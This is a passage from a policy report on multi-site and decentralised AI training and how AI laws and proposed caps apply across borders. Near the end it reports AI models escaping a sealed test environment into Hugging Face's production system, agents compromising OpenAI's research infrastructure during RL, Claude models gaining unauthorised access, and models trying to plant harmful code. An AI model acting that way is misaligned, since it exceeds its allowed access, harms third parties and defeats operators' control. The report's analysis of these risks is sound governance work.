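A company that owns several campuses can lay fast fibre between them and train in the ordinary way, with no loss in the quality of learning. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. These are probably the largest multi-site runs that companies have acknowledged, but the distances are not public and may have been short. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away.

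In the largest test with a published distance, NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. The run used 3,072 chips, roughly half at each site, and ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site. That distance would be enough to link several European countries, but the test used less than 4% of the chips that the nine-month frontier run needs.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a far larger case, with 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300–800 megawatts (MW) of spare capacity. Together they would use 10 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. This is 100 times the computing used to train Grok 4.

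The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI chose batches of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from research on how large a batch can usefully be. The run then takes 1.8 million steps, or about one every 4.8 seconds. The sites have to exchange their updates within a quarter of a second at each step to keep training from taking more than 5% longer.

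A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 km of fibre, which leaves most of the quarter-second for sending data. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Power companies might also be more willing to supply a few hundred megawatts in each of several places than 10 gigawatts in one.

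Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer large single campuses while they can get them. A network has more equipment that can fail and requires permits from more authorities, and a future training method might need more communication than the network can carry. Companies are still building bigger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Meta trained its recent Muse models with infrastructure that includes Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale cluster described in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026).

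But the industry is preparing for multi-site training. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing individual data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centres.

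An ocean would be a bigger obstacle than a land border. MAREA, a cable between the United States and Spain, can carry 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each link in Epoch AI's example needs. Even if the sites had the whole cable to themselves, each exchange would take nearly six seconds, longer than the training step. If they used DiLoCo and shared their changes once every 100 steps, the exchanges would add only about 1% to the training time.

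### Countries and firms that pool data centres

No group of governments is publicly known to have split a large pretraining run among their national data centres. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes what may be the closest project, which pretrains a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public infrastructure in the European Union. But countries can share a computer without splitting a run, by jointly paying for a machine in one place and dividing the time on it.

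American universities have pooled hardware on a smaller scale. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how researchers in Wisconsin split AI training into small jobs and sent them to machines around the country. This helps scientists who cannot get time on a large supercomputer, but it is a long way from pretraining a frontier model.

Start-ups that trained models over the internet with approved contributors provide better technical evidence. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, on different continents. The servers trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. The largest such run with approved contributors trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Psyche project.

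For governments, the obstacles may be more political than technical, because they would have to agree on who pays, what data to use and who may release the result. Splitting the run could make it easier to agree on data. Kryś and colleagues point out that each country could train on its own data without sending it abroad, which might let countries cooperate even if their laws restrict data exports.

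### Volunteers on the internet

Some projects let anyone with suitable hardware join. The largest is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* in March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with up to 20 at any one time. The project rewarded them through a blockchain and expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals have.

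In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Their connections ran at no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The exchanges were short because each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, in compressed form, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced the data sent more than 146-fold. To guard against cheats and faulty machines, a validator program checked whether a sample of contributions improved the model.

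| Run | Who could join | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | anyone with the hardware | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

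On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so better training data could explain much of the result. A larger run does not guarantee a better model. Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran.

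The training of Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary people's computers. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips. These chips have too little memory to hold the whole model, so Avraham and colleagues divided it into seven stages and gave each machine one. The machines passed compressed results from stage to stage over the internet. The system was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s.

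Both runs were cheap. At the rental prices used for the frontier run, Covenant-72B's computing would cost about $1.2 million and Pluralis-8B's about $65,000. A single donor can provide more computing than either run used. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated computing to support a Marin model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the model as having 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

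Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the compute used in the largest internet run has grown more slowly recently. It increased eightfold between the reports on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than for frontier models.

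Finding enough hardware is harder than connecting it. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 4% of the largest known training run. The Bitcoin network is much bigger, with equipment worth about $30 billion, but the equipment's owners expect to earn money from it. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet could grow a great deal and still not reach the frontier this decade.

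### What changes for host countries?

Splitting a run across several sites reduces the land and power needed at each site but, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss, increases the total number of chips needed. The table applies that estimate to the nine-month run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Equal sites | H100s in total | Power per site | Rental cost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | 95 MW | $1.3 billion |
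| 5 | 116,000 | 26 MW | $1.7 billion |
| 17 | 148,000 | 10 MW | $2.2 billion |

A country with one 10 MW site, which would need seven years to do this run alone, could therefore be one of 17 partners and pay about $130 million. The loss might be smaller than the table assumes if Google's results hold for larger models, and with fast dedicated fibre it might almost disappear. If it did, ten such sites would be enough. But if the largest runs kept growing at the recent rate, the partners would need five times as many chips to match the largest one a year later.

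Splitting a run also makes it easier for developers to stay in their own country. Four sites linked by fibre, each just under the 25 MW limit that some American towns have set, could do the frontier run together. A developer short of power could therefore spread its training across several American states instead of going abroad. Spreading the run this way would not avoid a national cap on training, because all four sites would be under the same government.

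If the UAE replaces its 5-gigawatt campus with smaller sites across the country, fast links could also let those sites train one model together. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites could continue if a drone hit one of them. But as with scattered RL, there would be more copies of the weights to protect.

### Who would have authority over the run?

Suppose a company based in country A splits a training run equally among data centres in five other countries. Each host country can inspect the site on its territory or shut it down. In an ordinary run, a shutdown would stop all training until the company removed that site from the network. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other four sites would keep training, and a run planned for nine months would take about eleven. Spreading the run over more sites would reduce the delay that any one host could cause.

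Hosting the syncer gives a country little extra power. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing than the sites it serves, so the company could keep a spare in another country. Country A has a stronger position if its laws cover what the company does abroad, because it can then give orders to the company's managers.

The hosts may also disagree about how large the run is. About 10^26 FLOP of training takes place in each country, for a total of 5 × 10^26. A host whose law counts only domestic computing will treat the run as a fifth of its real size. To count the total, it needs records from the company or the other governments. Kryś and colleagues say that a divided run would be difficult to detect unless cloud providers shared information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes more generally that distributed training can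 undermine rules that rely only on finding large clusters.

Kryś and colleagues consider whether anyone is in charge of a training run crucial to questions of authority. They use "distributed" only for training that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and call training without a central coordinator "decentralised". A government can order a coordinator to stop, but in a fully decentralised run it could stop only the participants within its reach, and the others could reorganise and continue. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a system might have nobody obvious to hold accountable and no obvious point at which to intervene.

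Researchers found in 2025 that no training system had become fully decentralised, and the largest runs since then have also relied on identifiable organisations. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates to the model through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company. In the Pluralis-8B run, a single program controlled which machines could join, and Pluralis ran the services that monitored the training and saved its progress. A court could have given orders to either company.

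If five governments ran the project together using DiLoCo, each would finish with a full copy of the model. Any of them could then publish the weights, remove the safeguards or continue training alone, even if the other four objected. Pluralis's approach of giving each participant only one part of the model could prevent this, because no government could run the model without the others. But nobody has tried it on a model anywhere near the frontier, and whoever stored the complete backups would still have a full copy.

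Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because a split training run needs just as many chips as one at a single site. Five host countries that depend on Nvidia chips would therefore also have to consider the US government, whose chip rule of November 2026 already treats linked data centres as one.

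## Which activities do laws and proposed limits cover, and do they reach abroad?

A government that cannot inspect a foreign data centre may still be able to regulate the model trained there. Suppose country A requires safety tests for every frontier model sold to its residents. A developer that trains in country B must still run the tests to sell in A, so it can't avoid them by moving the training. But if A only limits the size of training runs on its own territory, the developer can train in B and sell the model in A without breaking the rule.

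To close that gap, A has to regulate something else the training depends on. It can give orders to the company if the company's headquarters, managers or money are in A. It can also restrict the hardware, as the United States does with its licences for chips in overseas data centres. If A has no power over the training site, the company or the chips, its limit on training has no effect.

The laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report serious incidents. Caps on the size of a training run, which would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, have so far appeared only in proposals.

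### The European Union's AI Act

*Article 2* of the AI Act applies the Act's rules for general-purpose models to any provider that places one on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The article also covers foreign companies that supply or use AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, if someone uses the output in the EU.

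The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's executive intends to apply these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language or text-prompted images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

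The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which costs roughly $25 million at the rental prices used for the frontier run. The provider must then also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable or influential enough.

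The threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Everything the provider does to a model after the large pretraining run begins counts as part of the same model, and the provider must track compute throughout. A developer could not avoid the threshold by pretraining a small model and adding most of the compute through RL. Splitting the run among five countries would not help either, because the total does not depend on where the chips are. If a consortium trains the model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

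Some duties start before training does. A developer has to estimate the run's total computing in advance and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 FLOP. A company that planned to sell its model in the EU would have to give this notice even if it did all the training in Abu Dhabi. The Commission could not demand the information from a company with no such plan.

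Under the Commission's broad interpretation, a developer can place a model on the market through an app, an API or a public download page, even if it charges nothing. Publishers of open-weight models avoid some paperwork, but not the duties for systemic risk. A foreign developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

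The Act is less clear about internal deployment. The guidelines count a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company that used an unreleased model only to design its successor could argue that this exception applies.

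### Who is responsible for a modified model?

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the change is large enough. The Commission's test compares the computing for the modification with the computing for the original:

Modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. Modifying a systemic-risk model past this point produces another systemic-risk model, but the modifier only has to document its own changes and data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

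Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limit. The billion-token job on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1/80 of the computing set by the lower of the two fallback figures. Large-scale distillation can also stay below the limit. Training a student model on 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the limit would be about 10^24 FLOP if the student started from a base like Kimi K2.

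At the other extreme, Cursor's further training for Composer 2.5 used more than five times as much computing as the base model's pretraining. By the Commission's test, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2.5 in the EU. Its own share of the training, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, would also exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Cursor could still argue that a programming model is not general-purpose or lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models.

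So the Act's model rules give a company no reason to move ordinary fine-tuning to a haven, because it could do the same work in Paris without becoming a provider. Other laws, and the rules on particular uses of AI, would still apply to how it used the resulting model.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

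California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or about $250 million of rented computing. The FLOP total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a large company could not escape these duties by training through a small subsidiary like the one registered in Kuala Lumpur.

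Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of the frontier run. Moving abroad would cost a developer far more than obeying this law or paying the penalties for several violations.

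SB 53 doesn't specify where the developer, the chips or the customers must be, and neither of its thresholds depends on location, so a Californian company that trained in the UAE would still be covered. California's power over a foreign developer with no office, assets or customers in the state is much less clear. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and a judgment against such a company would be hard to collect.

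New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds almost word for word, but it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model trained in country B is therefore covered if the developer offers it to New Yorkers.

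MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this clause may protect the act from claims that it interferes unconstitutionally with trade between states. It also notes that the final version no longer covers distilled models. A company that trains a student model on the answers of another company's model would therefore fall under New York's act only if the student itself passed 10^26 FLOP.

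New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
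|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | in force, with fines since August | in force | starts 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | same as California |
| Post-training by the developer | counts | counts | counts |
| Modification by another company | new provider above one third of the original compute | no separate threshold | no separate threshold |
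| Internal use | covered in some cases | covered | covered |
| Reach abroad | any model offered in the EU | no territorial clause | any model at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York |

The two state laws could still lose force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

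### Does any law count inference?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the AI Act, a US executive order and Britain's code of practice for frontier AI, and finds that all three attach duties to training compute but not to inference. The US order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. The British code is voluntary.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing risks while the models are in use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Ansari did not include in the comparison, require large developers to assess internal use. But the state laws apply these duties only to models above a training-compute threshold, and the AI Act usually does the same. The main exception is the Commission's power to designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or impact. No amount of inference automatically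 triggers the duties under any of these laws. A host with one percent of the chips projected for 2025–2027 could run hundreds of thousands of agents on a model trained just below 10^25 FLOP without automatically triggering the EU's systemic-risk rules.

Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a very capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a trained model, or let a model use far more computing power when it answers. Only the last requires no extra training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts and reason for longer.

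Governments could regulate inference more directly, for example through the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found commercial technology already in use for fifteen of them. But the methods depend on a cooperative operator, and none was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Inference rules could therefore do little about a haven whose government was the operator.

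### Proposed caps and bans

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further than any current law. It would cap pretraining at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23, and require countries to register their computing clusters. Renting that much compute would cost about $2.5 million for pretraining and $250,000 for post-training at the usual prices. The table applies the thresholds to models and training jobs of different sizes.

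| Activity | Approximate FLOP | EU systemic-risk threshold | California and New York threshold | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | below | below | allowed |
| Distillation from 151 million exchanges | 1.4 × 10^23 | below | below | slightly over the post-training cap |
| Pretraining Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | below | below | three times the cap |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | above | below | at least 170 times the post-training cap |
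| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | below | far over |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | above | above | far over |

Registration is essential to enforcing a cap this low. The 85,000 H100s in the nine-month frontier run could complete 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours, so an inspector who came once a month could easily miss an illegal run. With a register, inspectors would at least know which sites need constant supervision.

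A treaty could also deal with the haven problem directly, because each member would enforce the caps on its own territory and would not have to apply its laws inside other member countries. But a treaty does not bind countries that stay out, and the caps would give those countries more activities to attract, including some distillation and RL that no current law restricts.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A developer could not avoid a capability test by training more efficiently, but it might not know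 whether its model had a forbidden trait until training was well under way. American courts generally assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the bill's wording would decide whether an American company could do the work in B.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a less drastic law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

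The waiting period would restrict one use of a model inside the company, even if the model never reached a customer. If the law applied only at home, a developer could lawfully train its model there, copy the weights to B and start using it for research the next day. To prevent that, the law would have to apply to the company wherever it ran the model. Anthropic would have to follow such a law, but so would its American competitors, and a slower pace might suit a company that was already ahead.

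### Regulating companies instead of models

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers as a whole. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

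Their case against compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but was almost certainly too small to meet SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from an earlier point. It is also unclear whether the law should cover a powerful successor that a developer trains below the threshold using a more efficient design invented by a covered model. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

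Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of rules triggered by dangerous abilities, because developers might avoid looking for them. This is a serious problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which depends on someone identifying the forbidden traits. Regulating the whole company can also cover risks that do not come from a particular model, such as a company letting a foreign government steal an important training method or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

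Company-based rules are also harder to avoid by moving hardware. If a covered company rents chips in B, it has still spent the money, and its managers in A are still responsible. The rules can also cover its internal deployment, even if the model never leaves the foreign data centre. They become less effective when the company itself moves, or when a newcomer that has never had a presence in A sets up in B.

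A spending threshold could also miss developers that spend less. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on research computing in the twelve months they disclosed. Even with staff and other costs, both probably spent well under $1 billion. A lower threshold would include them, but it would also cover many more domestic companies.

Fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 103–306 by the end of 2028. They expected the number above 10^26 FLOP to rise from two to 45–148 over the same period. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover a steadier number, about 14–16 new models a year. The paper's totals include models that would fall outside EU and US rules because their developers train and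 offer them only in other countries, such as China.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) regards thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and recommends ways to change both the numbers and what they measure. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must take into account whether outsiders can check if a developer is covered. The law also uses two measures, with training compute identifying the models and revenue identifying the companies with the most duties.

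### Do large markets export their rules?

A large market can influence companies that its government has no power over. If California requires a warning label on a product, a manufacturer may put the label on every unit it sells because running two production lines costs more. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995. Other governments may also copy the rule, as twelve eastern states sought to do with California's car-emission standards in 1994.

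*A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2022) estimated the chance that Californian AI rules would change how companies behaved elsewhere. The estimate was about 80% for both rules on training data and risk-based rules like those the EU was then planning, but only about 20% for rules triggered by a number of FLOP. These are one researcher's judgments, based on five conditions that the legal scholar Anu Bradford had proposed for the EU's influence.

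Josephson thought FLOP-based rules could meet three of the conditions: California has a large market, it could set up a capable regulator, and developers could not escape by moving if the rule applied to every model sold in the state. The other two are public support for strict rules and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. Josephson found almost no public discussion of limits on model size. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could cheaply offer California an earlier, less capable copy below the threshold.

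A rule based on where training takes place would be even less effective. Josephson considered it easy to evade even within the United States, since Google already trained models with no data centres in California and two just across the border in Nevada.

One reason for the low estimate is now out of date. California's legislature passed FLOP-based bills in both 2024 and 2025, so there was some political support. New York's governor then opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final law closely follows California's.

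But New York copied the law itself, whereas Josephson's 20% was about companies that follow California's rules where no law requires them to. The law New York adopted was also fairly mild, so its example does not show that a foreign government would copy a hard cap, especially if that government hoped to attract the developers that the cap drove away.

Developers' compliance with SB 53 outside California would be weak evidence too. The law mainly requires them to publish documents, and a safety plan on a company's website is available everywhere. The legislature also noted that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. If A capped the size of models sold there, a developer could sell a small model in A and a large one elsewhere, as Josephson expected.

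The EU's influence abroad is weakest for models that nobody sells. Bradford observed that the EU has had little success in exporting human rights standards, because its main leverage is access to its market. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research does not need access to any market for that model.

### Two developers in the same haven

Suppose two companies from country A, Alder and Birch, each train a frontier model in country B, which has no AI law. Alder keeps its headquarters in A and sells its model there. Birch moves its headquarters and managers to B, uses its model for research and never sells it in A.

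| A's rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs in A | not covered | not covered |
| Safety tests for every model sold in A | covered | not covered |
| Duties for models developed, deployed or operating in A | covered because it sells there | not covered unless some of the work stays in A |
| Duties for companies that spend over $1 billion on AI research | covered | covered on paper at most |
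| Export licences for chips, if A controls the supply | covered | covered |
| Treaty cap, if B has joined | covered by B | covered by B |

Alder escapes only the rule about location. It might also try to escape the sales rule by keeping its large model abroad and selling in A a smaller model distilled from it. This would be risky under the European approach. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model, possibly including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it could argue that the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's. A company-based rule would avoid that argument because it would cover Alder whatever it sold.

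Only export licences and the treaty reach Birch. A could still regulate companies on its own territory that resell Birch's model or build it into their products, much as the EU guidelines do. But if Birch published the weights, people in A could download them, and A would have no practical way to punish Birch for it.

To get this freedom, Birch gives up A's customers, and probably many of its investors and staff. If A were the United States, few private developers could do that, since a company at the frontier now spends billions of dollars on computing every quarter. A government-backed developer would need the customers much less.

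## Which activities carry the risks that limits are meant to prevent?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. According to rud.is (2026), a security blog that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Fable 5 has classifiers that block more kinds of request, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* that Anthropic separated access and safety controls from the core model instead of making the model less capable. The same training therefore produced both products, and they differ in risk because of the software around the weights and who may use them.

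Before a model can do serious harm, a developer has to create the capability, the safeguards have to be missing or fail, and somebody has to run the model. These steps can happen in different countries and months apart. A limit on frontier AI reduces a risk only if it covers a step the risk depends on, and a haven undermines the limit only if it hosts that step.

### Biological and cyber attacks

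Models learn most of what they know about pathogens from the text they read in pretraining, which is why filtering that text worked so well in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Post-training then makes a model better at applying the knowledge, such as by working out why a laboratory procedure failed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological weapons, so it added filters on the model's answers and stronger protection for the weights.

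Using the model takes very little computing. Someone planning a biological attack might need a few hundred answers, which would cost a few dollars on a model with 70 billion parameters. The attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a data centre provides. Limiting a country's inference capacity would therefore barely reduce this risk. The activities that matter for this risk are creating the capability and removing the safeguards.

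There is little public evidence on biology. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) links removable guardrails to both biological and cyber capabilities, but the AISI analysis it reports tested only hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from those tests.

For hacking, more of the capability comes from post-training. Moonshot more than doubled Kimi K3's score on its hacking test without pretraining a new model. Scale also matters much more, because an attacker can send many agents against many targets. One of AISI's exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight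 model. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 120 attempts with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek.

However, more attempts do not fully make up for less skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the exercise as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. The simulated network also had no defenders.

An attacker can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that cyber risk increasingly comes from the whole system: the model, the software that runs it as an agent, its tools and its freedom to act alone. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in cyber defence, but the point is sound. Building better tools for an existing model takes programmers and some inference, so a cap on training would not affect it.

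### Theft of weights

A developer has weights worth stealing well before it releases a model, because a training run regularly saves copies of them in case the hardware fails. The risk of theft lasts as long as any copy exists and grows with the number of sites that hold one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At level 3, a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Levels 4 and 5 are for defending against attacks by states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3.

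A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would get the hacking ability of Mythos 5 without the classifiers, and could cheaply train away any remaining refusals. Even a perfectly enforced cap on training in Country A would not remove this danger, because models that existed before the cap could still be stolen. Moving such a model to a haven to run inference there would add to the danger if the haven's data centre was less secure.

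### Loss of control before release

Loss of control means that a model acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it or undo the results. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that arose while it was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that the models broke out of a sealed testing environment and into the production system of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the benchmark.

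OpenAI had not yet released the latest model involved. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 28 July that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was in Washington to push for the model's speedy release. The model had therefore broken into another company's computers while still in testing. Testing is inference, because the model runs but its weights do not change.

Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026) adds a case at Meta. It also quotes the journalist Eric Geller on AISI's own tests, in which models tried to plant harmful code in open-source software that other people download. Geller pointed out that the models were not set up as they would be in real use. The incidents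 are therefore good evidence of what these models can do with tools, but weak evidence of how often a customer's model would misbehave.

Loss of control can also happen during reinforcement learning (RL), because the model attempts tasks with real tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated computers for training tasks, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A model has far less opportunity for this during pretraining, because it only predicts text and has no tools.

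If country A capped pretraining, a developer could still lose control of a model trained before the cap, in any country that let the model act on a network. An agent running in a data centre in country B can attack a company in A over the internet while its weights stay in B.

### Internal deployment

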